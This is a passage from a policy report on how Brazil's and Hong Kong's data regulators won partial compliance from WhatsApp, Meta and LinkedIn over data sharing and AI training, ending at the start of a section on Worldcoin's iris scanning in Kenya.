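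WhatsApp had been giving user data to Facebook since 2016, under an earlier revision of its terms, although many people believed in 2021 that it was about to start. The 2021 version described the practice in more detail and covered a new service for businesses. Private chats stayed encrypted, but a shop could now hire Facebook to store and manage its chats with customers, which gave Facebook access to those messages.

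WhatsApp's separate European policy barred other Facebook companies from using WhatsApp data for their own purposes. Brazilians had no such protection, although Brazil's law closely resembles Europe's.

Millions of people worldwide downloaded the rival apps Signal and Telegram, and on 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May. A timeline by Idec (2021), a Brazilian consumer organisation, records injunctions in Argentina and Colombia. It also lists Chile, South Africa and Nigeria. Nigeria's competition authority later fined Meta over the policy. The January postponement is the best evidence in this case for the reputational explanation, because WhatsApp gave way within eleven days, when most regulators had only asked questions. But the delay did WhatsApp little harm, and the company did not withdraw its ultimatum.

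### Sanctions on hold

Brazil's data protection law took effect in September 2020, but Congress had postponed the articles on sanctions. MPF, Senacon, Cade and ANPD (2021), the four public bodies that handled the case, noted in their joint recommendation to WhatsApp on 7 May 2021 that these articles, 52 to 54, would apply only from 1 August 2021 under article 65.

Article 52 lets the authority fine a company up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais (then about 9 million dollars) for each infringement. The authority can also publicise an infringement or stop a company from processing the data involved. Facebook earned 9 million dollars in under an hour in 2021, so such a fine would be small for the company even once the authority could impose it. Article 53 required the authority to publish a method for calculating fines, which it did only in February 2023.

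The authority had few staff even for the work it was allowed to do. It began with 30 people, which one official interviewed for the study estimated was enough for a tenth of its ideal agenda. It was part of the President's office until June 2022, when it became an autonomous agency.

### Three more agencies

According to the case file ANPD has released, the authority asked WhatsApp, within a week of the announcement, to explain the data sharing. On 22 March ANPD completed a technical note with fourteen recommendations. Nine days later Idec complained to ANPD, the consumer secretariat and the federal prosecutors. When ANPD asked in late April which recommendations WhatsApp had adopted, the company replied that it was still analysing them and wanted a meeting.

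On 7 May, with eight days left before the new terms took effect, three other bodies joined the authority. They were the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), which can sue on the public's behalf, the competition authority (Cade) and the consumer secretariat in the Ministry of Justice (Senacon). Their joint recommendation asked WhatsApp to:

- postpone the policy until it had adopted the regulators' recommendations;
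- keep the full service for users who refused the new terms;
- carry out the measures in the March technical note.

They also asked Facebook not to use any data collected under the new policy until the agencies reached a view. The companies had until 10 May, the following Monday, to agree. Otherwise the prosecutors might file a civil suit, and the other three agencies might take measures of their own.

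The recommendation was not binding, but some of its signatories could impose heavy fines or sue. Cade can fine a company up to 20 per cent of its turnover in the line of business concerned, and the signatories warned that cutting off users who refused to share data with Facebook could be an abuse of market dominance. In December 2019, Senacon had fined Facebook 6.6 million reais over the Cambridge Analytica affair. The prosecutors eventually sued for 1.7 billion reais, or about 320 million dollars. If WhatsApp had put its chance of losing such a case at 3 per cent, the expected cost would have been roughly the same as the largest single fine the data protection authority could ever impose.

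Prosecutors, competition officials and consumer officials had no legal duty to join in. *Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation*, which draws on interviews in March 2022 with nine people from the four bodies, found that personal acquaintance mattered a great deal. Officials at Senacon, the consumer agency, already got on well with those at the data protection authority, someone at Cade, the competition authority, telephoned, and Cade knew the prosecutors. The bodies had signed cooperation agreements, but one official called these necessary but not sufficient. Several feared that separate investigations would produce contradictory orders, and one thought that all four wanted to be seen acting on the issue of the moment.

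The data protection authority also needed allies because it was a latecomer with a tiny staff and risked being swamped by what older agencies were already doing. This weakness helped create the coalition, which made the authority harder to ignore. However, the interviews don't show why WhatsApp gave way, because all the interviewees were on the government's side.

### Ninety days, then indefinitely

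WhatsApp met all four agencies on 12 May. The next day it promised in writing that, for 90 days after 15 May, the update would not cause any accounts to be deleted or any user in Brazil to lose features. It also offered to help the agencies write a press release about the promise. It did not promise to postpone the policy or to stop Facebook from using the data.

The 90 days would end on 13 August, twelve days after the authority's power to impose sanctions took effect. WhatsApp had agreed not to act against its users until the authority could punish it. Its lawyers presumably knew that date, which was in the joint recommendation. Brazil is therefore a less clear case of a regulator that cannot fine than Uganda, where no larger penalty was coming.

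On 25 May a WhatsApp representative emailed the authority to say that the company would not limit the app even after the 90 days. It would remind users about the new terms from time to time, especially when they first tried to use a related feature. ANPD (2021) quoted the email in its second technical note, dated 30 June.

It is not clear that the joint recommendation caused this, because within days WhatsApp told journalists that the same applied to all its users, and credited discussions with various authorities and privacy experts. It had already given a similar assurance to India, its largest market. On 18 May India's technology ministry had given the company seven days to respond to a demand that it withdraw the policy, and that deadline fell on the day of the email to Brazil. On 11 May Hamburg's data protection commissioner had barred Facebook for three months from using German users'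 WhatsApp data for its own purposes.

Brazil therefore deserves only part of the credit for the final decision. The 90-day promise was more clearly Brazil's doing, but it went only a little further than WhatsApp's public position. The company had said in early May that it would not delete any accounts on the 15th. Turkey, whose competition authority can fine heavily, got a better result. The authority had opened an investigation in January, and in mid-May it announced that WhatsApp would not apply the update to any Turkish user.

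WhatsApp also gave up little by making the concession. The prosecutors and Idec said WhatsApp had acknowledged by February 2021 that the great majority of users had accepted the new terms, according to a later ruling by a federal court that summarised their case (2ª Vara Cível Federal de São Paulo, 2024). Cutting off the rest would have hurt WhatsApp as well, since a messaging app is less useful to everyone when some of their contacts disappear from it, so complying may even have saved the company money.

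If the prosecutors are right, WhatsApp also did not fully keep its word. They found that users could not message certain business accounts until they accepted the terms. WhatsApp removed the notices requiring acceptance in late 2023, while the prosecutors were questioning it about them.

### The fourteen recommendations

WhatsApp conceded far less on the policy itself. The technical note of 30 June compares the company's answers with the authority's March requests.

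| Recommendation | WhatsApp's answer | Authority's view, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the link to the page on data shared with Facebook | Said it had done so | Met |
| Add a section on Brazilian law to the policy | Added one | Met |
| Repair links that led to the old 2020 policy | Repaired them | Met |
| Publish the data protection officer's name | Declined, but gave the name to the authority in confidence | Explanation accepted |
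| Match each kind of data to a purpose and legal basis | Declined, because the law did not require it and users would gain little | Partly accepted |
| Explain users' rights prominently in the policy | Said the policy already did | Partly met |
| Correct a misleading reference to consent | Kept the wording but offered to clarify it | Partly accepted |
| Strengthen secure deletion of data | Said it deleted data within 90 days of an account's closure | Partly met |
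| Assess the privacy risks of integrating WhatsApp Business | Refused, because it only handled that data on behalf of businesses | Not met |
| Explain what data businesses receive | Said existing links covered it | Not met |
| Identify any sensitive data it might handle | Said it handled none | Not met |
| Explain how it handles children's data | Said the policy already covered all users | Not met |
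| Keep inventories of data, records of its use and controls on contracts | Said it needed guidance from the authority first | Not met |
| Add privacy protections beyond encryption | Said its safeguards were already effective | Not met |

WhatsApp readily repaired links and added a section, but it resisted requests for documents that would have shown what it did with data, most clearly the risk assessment. It said it was a mere processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions, and that the businesses using the service were responsible for any assessment. The authority replied that it was asking about the connection between the business service and the main app, where WhatsApp was plainly in charge. It also pointed out that WhatsApp's own terms for businesses let WhatsApp and Facebook use the information to develop and market their own products, which a processor would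 have no reason to do.

WhatsApp's refusal to match data to purposes mattered most. Its policy listed the data it collected and, separately, the uses of that data, without connecting the two. Its help page named several kinds of data that it shared with Facebook, then added that it might share anything else listed in the policy. ANPD called this a patchwork quilt and concluded that Facebook could receive every kind of data that WhatsApp collected. If so, ANPD said, neither of WhatsApp's legal grounds, performance of a contract and legitimate interests, would justify the sharing.

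Some of WhatsApp's other answers were weak. It said it did not handle sensitive data because it could not read encrypted messages, but the authority replied that the photos and videos users post to Status can reveal their religion, politics or health. On children, WhatsApp pointed to its minimum age of 13 and its channels for reporting younger users. The authority cited a 2018 survey in which 72 per cent of Brazilian internet users aged 9 to 17 reported having a WhatsApp profile, more than for any other platform.

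Having reached these conclusions, the authority issued more recommendations. With a month to go before its sanctions took effect, it could do little else.

### A clean bill of health, and a dissent

WhatsApp replied formally to the second note on 30 August 2021, four weeks after the sanctions took effect, and sent more documents in October. In May 2022 the authority concluded that WhatsApp and Facebook had carried out everything in the March note and the joint recommendation. Cade and Senacon agreed and saw no need for further measures. But the authority opened a separate investigation into data sharing between WhatsApp and Facebook, which had caused the original alarm.

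The timing suggests that the power to fine mattered, since WhatsApp rejected several of these recommendations in May 2021 and the authority was satisfied a year later. But WhatsApp was also under growing pressure in Europe, where Ireland's regulator announced a fine of 225 million euros against it in September 2021 for failing to explain its use of data properly. The company rewrote its European policy that November, and some of the work for Brazil may have come from the same effort.

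It is also unclear how much WhatsApp had done. The prosecutors refused to endorse the authority's analysis and, as Cruz (2022) reported in *MPF aponta falhas graves dentro do WhatsApp*, thought the policy still needed important changes. They wanted a single document with numbered paragraphs and doubted that legitimate interests could justify everything WhatsApp did. They also thought the authority had focused too narrowly on data protection law and neglected consumer law.

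The prosecutors later said in court that they had not seen the authority's case file when it asked them to endorse its findings. The authority's verdict is therefore hard to check, as is Uganda's announcement in 2026 that WhatsApp had completed its corrective measures. In both countries, most of the known results were compliance on paper, and there is no sign that WhatsApp shared less data with Facebook.

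*Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation* attributes the split partly to the authority's shortage of staff and the agencies' different powers and pace. This is plausible, but the interviews took place two months before the final verdicts, so the officials could not have been explaining those verdicts directly.

### The prosecutors sue

The legal action threatened in May 2021 came on 16 July 2024, when the prosecutors in São Paulo and Idec sued both WhatsApp and the data protection authority. Idec (2024) called it the largest data protection lawsuit in Brazil's history. The plaintiffs accused the authority of denying Idec access to its files, withholding documents from the prosecutors and letting its investigation of data sharing stall. They invited the authority to join their side of the case if it opened the files.

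The plaintiffs calculated their claim for damages from WhatsApp's European fines. They divided 230.5 million euros in fines by the company's 116 million European users and multiplied the result by its 147 million Brazilian users, which came to about 291 million euros, or 1.7 billion reais. This shows how a ruling in one country can determine the size of a claim in another, as firms fear under the precedent-avoidance explanation. But the ruling came from Ireland, which already had the power to fine, and Brazil's 2021 recommendations have led to nothing similar.

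On 14 August 2024 a judge of the 2ª Vara Cível Federal de São Paulo granted much of the plaintiffs' request as an interim measure. WhatsApp had to stop sharing Brazilians' data for the Meta companies' own purposes, such as advertising, giving them the terms it already offered Europeans. It faced a fine of 200,000 reais (about 36,000 dollars) for each day it disobeyed. It also had 90 days to add buttons that let users refuse any processing that messaging did not require. The judge saw no good reason to protect some users more than others because of where they lived, and counted the authority's failure to finish its investigation in three years as a reason to act.

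WhatsApp won one point when the judge accepted that the share of users who had agreed to the 2021 policy was a trade secret. It had also tried to defend the authority's conduct, but the judge declined to consider those arguments because WhatsApp could not plead another party's case. WhatsApp presumably valued the authority's approval, since it was willing to defend it in court.

It is unclear what happened to the injunction on appeal or whether WhatsApp built the buttons. Idec noted at the time that any damages would depend on a final decision. The injunction therefore shows what a Brazilian court was willing to order, but not how WhatsApp responded.

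### Meta's AI training, 2024

By 2024 Brazil's data protection authority could issue fines, and it soon used a daily fine against Meta, WhatsApp's parent company. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on people's public Facebook and Instagram posts. It had told Europeans directly, then paused the plan in Europe in June at the Irish regulator's request. *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024) is a complaint that Idec sent to Brazil's data protection authority and Cade on 26 June.

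On 2 July the authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data for AI training, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) for each day it failed to comply. It found that Meta had probably relied on an unsuitable legal ground, told users too little, made it too hard for them to object and failed to protect children. Meta called the decision a step backwards for innovation and asked the authority to reconsider, but the authority refused. In mid-July Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil. The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make objecting easier and exclude data from anyone under 18. Meta then resumed its plans and launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October.

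Meta changed its business for about two months, a much bigger concession than WhatsApp made in 2021. The fine does not explain this well, since a full year of disobedience would have cost Meta about 3.3 million dollars, a trivial sum for a company spending tens of billions a year on AI infrastructure. The order itself probably mattered more, because it was binding and the law allowed the authority to take stronger measures if Meta ignored it, including a ban on processing the data. Meta could also satisfy the authority fairly easily, since it had already prepared notices and an objection form for Europe. It gave up two months and some data but kept the right to train on adults' posts unless they objected.

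Meta withdrew its AI tools even though the authority's order covered only training. It may have been cautious about where the tools' data ended up, or it may have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were losing because of regulation. The second motive would fit the precedent explanation, because the withdrawal would warn other regulators against similar orders.

### Brazil's other agencies

Meta has been more willing to fight when an agency threatened a larger part of its business. Cade issued an injunction against new WhatsApp terms that affected rival companies' AI chatbots, but Meta persuaded a federal court to suspend it, according to MLex's *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms*. MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* reports that Meta also told Cade that a federal court had suspended its daily fine and ordered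 the two sides into conciliation talks. Cade has much greater power to fine than the data protection authority, yet Meta resisted it more. Heavier penalties do not reliably secure compliance when the order would cost the company more.

The data protection authority has become much more powerful. In August, Panho (2026) reported in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* that the authority had suspended live streams on the chat platform Discord and would next check whether other platforms and AI tools followed Brazil's internet law. The government still likes to use it alongside the prosecutors. In October, it asked both to examine whether Meta had broken digital laws, and sought an audit of Meta's automated systems and a civil suit, according to Marques (2026) in *Governo acionou ANPD e MPF para apurar se Meta violou leis digitais*.

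In November, InfoMoney's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026) reported that a court had barred Meta from using news content without permission. Meta had required anyone who wanted to keep using its platforms to accept its rules, much as WhatsApp had in January 2021.

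## Hong Kong: LinkedIn's pause on AI training, and letters signed by many regulators

Brazil's data protection authority gained the power to fine midway through its dispute with WhatsApp, but Hong Kong's privacy commissioner first sought a similar power in 2009 and still does not have it. Even so, LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, stopped training AI models on Hong Kong users' data in October 2024, eight days after the commissioner's office wrote to it.

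### Notices, courts and small fines

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) enforces the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, in force since 1996. If the office finds that a company has broken one of the ordinance's data protection principles, it can serve an enforcement notice with a deadline. The company commits an offence only if it ignores the notice.

The Legislative Council Secretariat's *Review of the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (2020) lists the maximum penalty for a first conviction as a fine of HK$50,000 (about 6,400 US dollars) and two years in prison, plus HK$1,000 for each day the offence continues. For later convictions, the maximum fine rises to HK$100,000 plus HK$2,000 a day, according to The Standard, a local newspaper. A company that continued the offence for a year after its first conviction would owe at most HK$415,000 (50,000 + 365 × 1,000),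 or about 53,000 US dollars, which LinkedIn earns in under two minutes.

Actual fines have been far smaller. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Amendments to Hong Kong Data Protection Law Regarding the PCPD's Sanctioning Powers* (2021) reports that courts had so far imposed fines of only HK$1,000 to HK$5,000 for ignoring a notice. Hugill & Ip's *Penalties for Data Privacy Breaches* notes that courts have also convicted relatively few offenders since 1996, mostly over direct marketing.

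The weakness of Hong Kong's commissioner showed after Cathay Pacific, the city's main airline, disclosed in October 2018 that it had leaked the data of 9.4 million passengers. The commissioner served an enforcement notice, while Britain's regulator, acting for a small fraction of the same passengers, fined the airline 500,000 pounds.

### Removing doxxing posts

The office has had more success with a newer power. Since October 2021 it has been able to order online platforms to remove doxxing messages, which expose someone's personal details to harass them. PCPD's *Report on the Work of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2025) counts 2,072 orders to 53 platforms by the end of 2024, covering more than 33,600 messages. It reports a compliance rate of over 96 per cent, although most orders went to overseas operators.

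The maximum fine for ignoring one of these orders is again HK$50,000 on a first conviction, but here the basic deterrence model explains compliance quite well. The average order covers 16 messages. If deleting them takes US$100 worth of a moderator's time, complying is worthwhile once the platform sees a 1 in 64 chance of paying the full fine. Most large platforms also ban doxxing in their own rules, so they would often have removed the messages anyway if a user had reported them.

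The prison term probably matters too. In June 2021 the Asia Internet Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google and Facebook, warned the Hong Kong government that the planned law would expose companies' local staff to prosecution. It said companies could avoid the risk only by ceasing to invest and offer services in the city. A fine of 6,400 dollars alone would not have prompted that letter. The government passed the law, and the companies stayed.

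### Seventeen years of proposals

The commissioner proposed in 2009 that companies pay a monetary penalty for serious breaches. The government dropped the idea in April 2011, along with proposals to let the commissioner's office prosecute offenders and award compensation. Officials returned to the penalty idea after the Cathay Pacific leak.

By 2021 the plan for fines included an "administrative fine notice", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, an international law firm. The notice would set out the breach, the commissioner's findings and the reasons for the penalty, and the company would have at least 21 days to respond and 28 days to appeal. The government was also considering linking the maximum fine to worldwide turnover, which might have made it large enough to matter to a company like Microsoft. But the amendment that legislators passed that year dealt only with doxxing.

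Local businesses then slowed the remaining changes. In its report on 2024, the PCPD said that industry feared higher compliance costs for small firms, and that the government might phase the changes in. The Standard's *Government proposes reforms to Personal Data Privacy Ordinance amid rising breaches* reports that the responsible minister repeated the point to legislators. By February 2026, officials were considering tiered penalties (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong moves closer to privacy law overhaul, mulls tiered penalties*).

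A wave of hacking has made the plan more urgent. The office received 339 notifications of data breaches between January and 29 November 2026, over 50% more than in the same period of 2025. *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制* (李, 2026) adds that hackers caused 165 of them, 77 in October and November. The victims included a private hospital, the operator of the Octopus payment card and, again, Cathay Pacific.

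On 30 November the government announced 18 measures in response. One would change the law to let the commissioner fine organisations that control personal data and contractors that process it, on top of the existing criminal penalties. Officials will consult a Legislative Council panel on 21 December, according to *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (2026) from the government's news service, 香港政府新聞網. The announcement does not give the size of the fines or a date for a bill.

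Unlike WhatsApp in Brazil, LinkedIn therefore faced no definite prospect of larger fines when it answered the commissioner in 2024. Such fines had been under discussion for fifteen years but were still only a proposal.

### The pause

In September 2024 users noticed that LinkedIn had begun using their profiles and posts to train generative AI models. The setting was on by default. BBC News' *LinkedIn suspends AI training using UK user data* reports that the company had quietly opted in users around the world, except in the European Union, the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised concerns, and on 20 September it announced that LinkedIn had suspended training on British users' data.

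Hong Kong followed within two weeks. The PCPD's only action before the pause was a letter to LinkedIn on 3 October, expressing concern about the default setting and asking for an explanation. LinkedIn replied on 14 October that on 11 October it had stopped using Hong Kong users' data to train AI while it addressed the office's concerns, according to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Welcomes LinkedIn's Pause* (2024).

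The two sides then talked until April 2025. LinkedIn promised that Hong Kong users would keep control over whether it trained on their data, and that the training would comply with the ordinance. The office made recommendations but has not published them. On 17 September 2025 LinkedIn updated its terms to say that training would start on 3 November, and training began that day.

The pause lasted 388 days, and Hong Kong users got nearly seven weeks' warning of its end. The warning mattered because turning off the setting that allows training stops future training but does not undo past training. In 2024 users could refuse only after LinkedIn had started, whereas in 2025 they could refuse beforehand. PCPD's *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users' Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025) gave them instructions. LinkedIn did not add the setting as a concession, since it already existed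 in 2024.

The office had complained about the default setting but did not get it changed. It had an argument under Hong Kong law, because the ordinance's third principle requires a person's express and voluntary consent before a company uses their data for a new purpose, and someone who posted a CV in 2012 can hardly have expected it to train a chatbot. LinkedIn could argue that it needs no new consent because writing tools are directly related to the reason it collected the data. An enforcement notice would have tested that argument, but the office let LinkedIn proceed. It then told users how to "withdraw their consent", which implied that they had consented by doing nothing.

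On 3 November, LinkedIn also began sharing more data about Hong Kong and Canadian members with Microsoft for personalised advertising, including profile details, feed activity and responses to advertisements, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn expands AI training to include user data starting November 3*. This change suited LinkedIn's business, and the PCPD did not mention it in its statement on the new policy.

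### One policy for strong and weak regulators

The Hong Kong pause is most informative beside what LinkedIn did elsewhere.

| Place | Maximum fine for a breach | Late 2024 | From 3 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA | 4% of worldwide turnover, which the regulator imposes | No training from the start | Training on by default, with an off switch |
| United Kingdom | 4% of worldwide turnover, which the regulator imposes | Paused by 20 September | The same |
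| Switzerland | 250,000 francs, which a criminal court imposes on an individual | No training from the start | The same |
| Canada | None at federal level | Halted before the 2025 restart | The same, plus more advertising data for Microsoft |
| Hong Kong | HK$50,000, which a court imposes for ignoring a notice | Paused on 11 October | The same, plus more advertising data for Microsoft |
| United States | No general federal data protection law | Training continued | No change |

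The maximum European fine, four per cent of worldwide revenue, would have been 9.8 billion dollars based on Microsoft's 2024 financial year, about one and a half million times the Hong Kong maximum. On 24 October 2024, thirteen days after the Hong Kong pause began, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined LinkedIn 310 million euros for targeting advertising at members without a valid legal basis. If fines alone explained LinkedIn's behaviour, it would have paused in Europe and carried on in Hong Kong.

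Canada is a weaker comparison than it appears in the table, because since 2023 Quebec's authority has been able to impose penalties of up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. Switzerland is small, surrounded by the EU and often included in companies' European policies, so LinkedIn may never have considered it separately. Hong Kong has no neighbour like the EU, so LinkedIn's pause there is the hardest to explain by fines.

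LinkedIn gave up little by pausing, which explains much of its compliance. Hong Kong has about 7.5 million people and LinkedIn more than a billion members, so even if every resident had a profile, excluding them would have removed less than 1 per cent of the company's potential data. LinkedIn already kept a list of excluded places, and adding one more was presumably a small job. Mild worry about either headlines or an adverse ruling could therefore have been enough to persuade the company, and we cannot tell from this case which it was.

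The timing suggests that LinkedIn was following a European timetable. In March 2025 it told the Irish regulator that it planned to start training on Europeans' data in early November (DPC, 2025). Its talks with Hong Kong's regulator ended a month later. LinkedIn could have restarted training in Hong Kong that spring, but it waited another six months and restarted everywhere on the same day. Roughly half of Hong Kong's delay therefore came after the city's regulator had stopped negotiating. LinkedIn may have spent some of that time preparing notices, but it had launched in 2024 with much less formal preparation.

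European regulators also won more from LinkedIn. Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025) lists clearer notices, a narrower range of personal data, exclusion of under-18s, filters for sensitive information, risk assessments and a follow-up report to the regulator. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that LinkedIn shortened the period from which it would take data. In an update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), the ICO, Britain's regulator, reported that LinkedIn had made it easier to object and allowed more time to do so.

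Hong Kong gained some of these protections without any effort by its commissioner. PPC Land describes the exclusion of under-18s as a general rule of LinkedIn's AI policy, so Hong Kong teenagers seem to have received a protection that the Irish regulator counted among its own results. LinkedIn also promised European members that it would not share their data with Microsoft for AI training without further notice, but PPC Land reports no such promise to Hong Kong.

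Even in Europe, LinkedIn left AI training on by default. Pinsent Masons reports that the Dutch regulator warned in September 2025 that LinkedIn wanted data going back to 2003, from people who could not have foreseen this use. The Irish regulator did not approve LinkedIn's approach but saw no need for further intervention at that point, Tar (2025) notes in *LinkedIn revises EU AI training plans after Irish regulator's risk flagging*. Companies had grown bolder by then. In May 2025 a court in Cologne had refused to stop Meta from training AI on Europeans' public posts, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) describes Meta and LinkedIn as testing how strictly European regulators would enforce the rules.

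The precedent explanation accounts for LinkedIn's refusal to turn AI training off by default better than it accounts for the pause. A pause is temporary, involves no admission of wrongdoing and leaves no ruling for anyone to cite. Turning training off by default would have been permanent and easy for other regulators to copy. Doing so only in Hong Kong would have deprived LinkedIn of very little data, since the city supplies so little of it. But the Dutch regulator could then have asked why its users deserved less protection than Hong Kong's, and few users anywhere would have turned training on themselves. In the inequality, K was small for the pause and very large for the default. K was also large when Facebook refused the Canadian commissioner's recommendations in 2019.

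The pause set a small precedent. Britain announced its result on 20 September, and Hong Kong sent its letter thirteen days later with much the same complaint. But the precedent did not spread far. PPC Land reports that terms in "other regions" did not change, and the places where LinkedIn restarted in November 2025 do not include Singapore, South Korea or Brazil, all of which have regulators that can fine. Either those regulators never pressed LinkedIn, in which case sending a letter mattered more than having the power to fine, or they pressed it without success.

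Bad publicity explains why LinkedIn paused AI training in autumn 2024 better than it explains the terms LinkedIn set in 2025. LinkedIn gave way to Britain within days of the first news stories, when the criticism was loudest. A year later, the Dutch regulator's public warning did not change the start date or the default. Neither the commissioner nor the government is known to have threatened to block LinkedIn from the Hong Kong market.

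### The scraping letter

Hong Kong's regulator had already joined other regulators in writing to LinkedIn's owner. If firms fear that one authority's reasoning will spread to others, weak regulators can expect more attention when they show in advance that they agree with each other.

An early attempt came in July 2020, when the pandemic had moved meetings online. Hong Kong joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Gibraltar and Switzerland in an open letter about privacy to five video-calling companies. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Zoom replied and then met the regulators. Houseparty, an app owned by the games company Epic, did not reply. The regulators said so publicly, but they had no joint means of doing more.

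On 24 August 2023, a larger group of twelve authorities issued a joint statement on data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. The signatories came from Hong Kong, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. They sent the statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and invited them to explain within a month how they protected users' data from scrapers.

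The signatories' powers to fine differed widely. Britain and Norway could impose fines on the scale set by EU law. Colombia's limit was worth roughly half a million dollars, and Argentina's data protection law, which dates from 2000, capped a fine at 100,000 pesos, by then less than 300 dollars. A letter from Argentina alone would have posed little threat, but this one was also signed by regulators that the companies had to take seriously.

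The regulators told the platforms that information remains protected by privacy law in most countries even when anyone can view it, and that a mass scraping incident can count as a data breach that the company must report. They also recommended specific defences:

- a dedicated team to prevent and respond to scraping;
- limits on how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day;
- checks for accounts that behave like automated programs;
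- legal action against scrapers, including demands that they delete the data.

Several of the companies responded, and in talks lasting about a year they told the regulators that they already used many of these measures and that scrapers were becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary users. In October 2024 a somewhat larger group of authorities published a closing statement. They added that platforms should combine several defences, keep them up to date, and check that anyone allowed to scrape under contract respects the terms. They also said that companies must follow privacy law when they train AI models on data from their own platforms, an issue Hong Kong was then discussing with LinkedIn.

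Compliance with this letter is weak evidence of its influence, because the companies had their own reasons to fight scrapers. The data on their sites is valuable, and competitors were taking it without paying. LinkedIn had spent five years in American courts trying to stop a small analytics firm, hiQ Labs, from copying its public profiles. Meta had a much stronger reason to act than the letter, because Ireland had already fined it 265 million euros in November 2022, after scrapers collected the details of more than 500 million Facebook users.

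The regulators also did not publish any measure of scraping before and after. Their closing statement records what the companies told them, so it can be doubted for the same reason as the verdicts on WhatsApp in Uganda and Brazil. The clearest practical gain was access to the companies. By signing, the authorities of Morocco and Colombia joined a year of discussions with some of the world's largest platforms, whereas Google was months late in answering Uganda's data protection office.

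### AI training and AI images

The most widely supported text on AI training came from the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of more than 130 data protection authorities. At its meeting in Seoul in September 2025, members unanimously adopted a resolution, co-sponsored by Hong Kong, on using personal data to train AI models. According to the PCPD's summary, the resolution reaffirms that such training must comply with data protection law and stresses the need for closer cross-border cooperation on enforcement.

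LinkedIn announced in the week of that meeting that it would resume training on data from users in Europe, Canada and Hong Kong. As far as anyone has reported, the resolution did not lead it to change this plan, and the improvements the Irish regulator listed in November came from talks that had begun in March. The resolution binds no company. It also contains little that a company would dispute, since LinkedIn maintained that its training was lawful and the authorities had not agreed that turning training on by default was unlawful.

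In February 2026 some sixty authorities, including Hong Kong's, signed a joint statement on AI-generated images. About five times as many authorities signed it as signed the 2023 statement on scraping. They were worried about tools that produce realistic pictures of real people without their consent, especially sexual images and images of children. They called on companies to build in safeguards, explain what their tools can do, and remove harmful images quickly when people ask. But xAI, whose chatbot Grok had caused much of the alarm, had already restricted its image tools in January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, so the statement did not cause those restrictions.

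A joint statement can still raise the expected cost of a later ruling. Suppose an adverse decision in one country would cost a platform 1 million dollars in each of eleven others that copied it. If the company thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of copying it, the expected cost abroad is 1.1 million. If a joint statement persuades the company that the authorities already agree, and its estimate rises to 30 per cent, the expected cost is 3.3 million. This can influence a company only if some authority is likely to issue the first ruling, and no joint investigation of the platforms is known to have followed the scraping statements.

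Some regulators have gone further and investigated companies together. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the British ICO did this with 23andMe, an American genetic testing company, after hackers accessed the data of nearly seven million customers in 2023. They published their joint findings in June 2025. The ICO fined the company 2.31 million pounds, but the Canadian commissioner had no power to fine it.

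## Worldcoin: iris scanning in Kenya and other countries

LinkedIn could leave Hong Kong out of its AI training for a year without losing much. Tools for Humanity, based in San Francisco and Berlin, has much more to lose when a regulator tells it to stop, because it makes its product by scanning people's eyes. Since 2023, authorities in Africa, Europe, Asia and South America have ordered it to stop scanning or stop paying people for scans. Most could fine it only small sums.

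### The orb and the token

Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, founded the company with two partners. Its project launched worldwide in July 2023 as Worldcoin and has been called World since October 2024. A person who signs up looks into the orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and both irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a string of numbers, the iris code, and compares it with stored codes to check that the person has not signed up before. The person then gets a World ID, which they can use to show a website that they are a real and unique human without giving their name.

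New users also receive the project's cryptocurrency. In Kenya they got 25 tokens, then worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly 50 dollars.

The company now offers banks its proof of being human, along with checks on AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). It raised another $52.5 million that summer, according to International Business Times' *Sam Altman's World Network Just Raised Another $52.5 Million* (2026).

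A World ID becomes more useful to a bank as more people hold one, and the full version requires an iris scan by an orb. An order to stop scanning therefore ends the company's growth in that country. An order to stop giving out tokens may do nearly as much damage, since many people queue for them. Obeying either order counts as a business change on this report's scale. However, the company can still operate elsewhere, and in June 2024 it claimed 5.7 million users in more than 160 countries.

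### What Kenya's commissioner can do

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, unlike Uganda's office, can impose administrative fines, but they are trivial for an international company. Section 63 of the *Data Protection Act* caps them at 5 million shillings (about 35,000 dollars in 2023) or 1 per cent of the company's turnover the previous year, whichever is lower. Five million shillings is the value of the tokens Tools for Humanity gave to about 714 people.

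Kenyan law caps a fine at the lower of two figures, one of which is 1 per cent of revenue, whereas European law uses the higher of its two. In September 2022 the company's lawyers told the commissioner that its German arm had no revenue, so the largest possible fine on that arm may have been zero.

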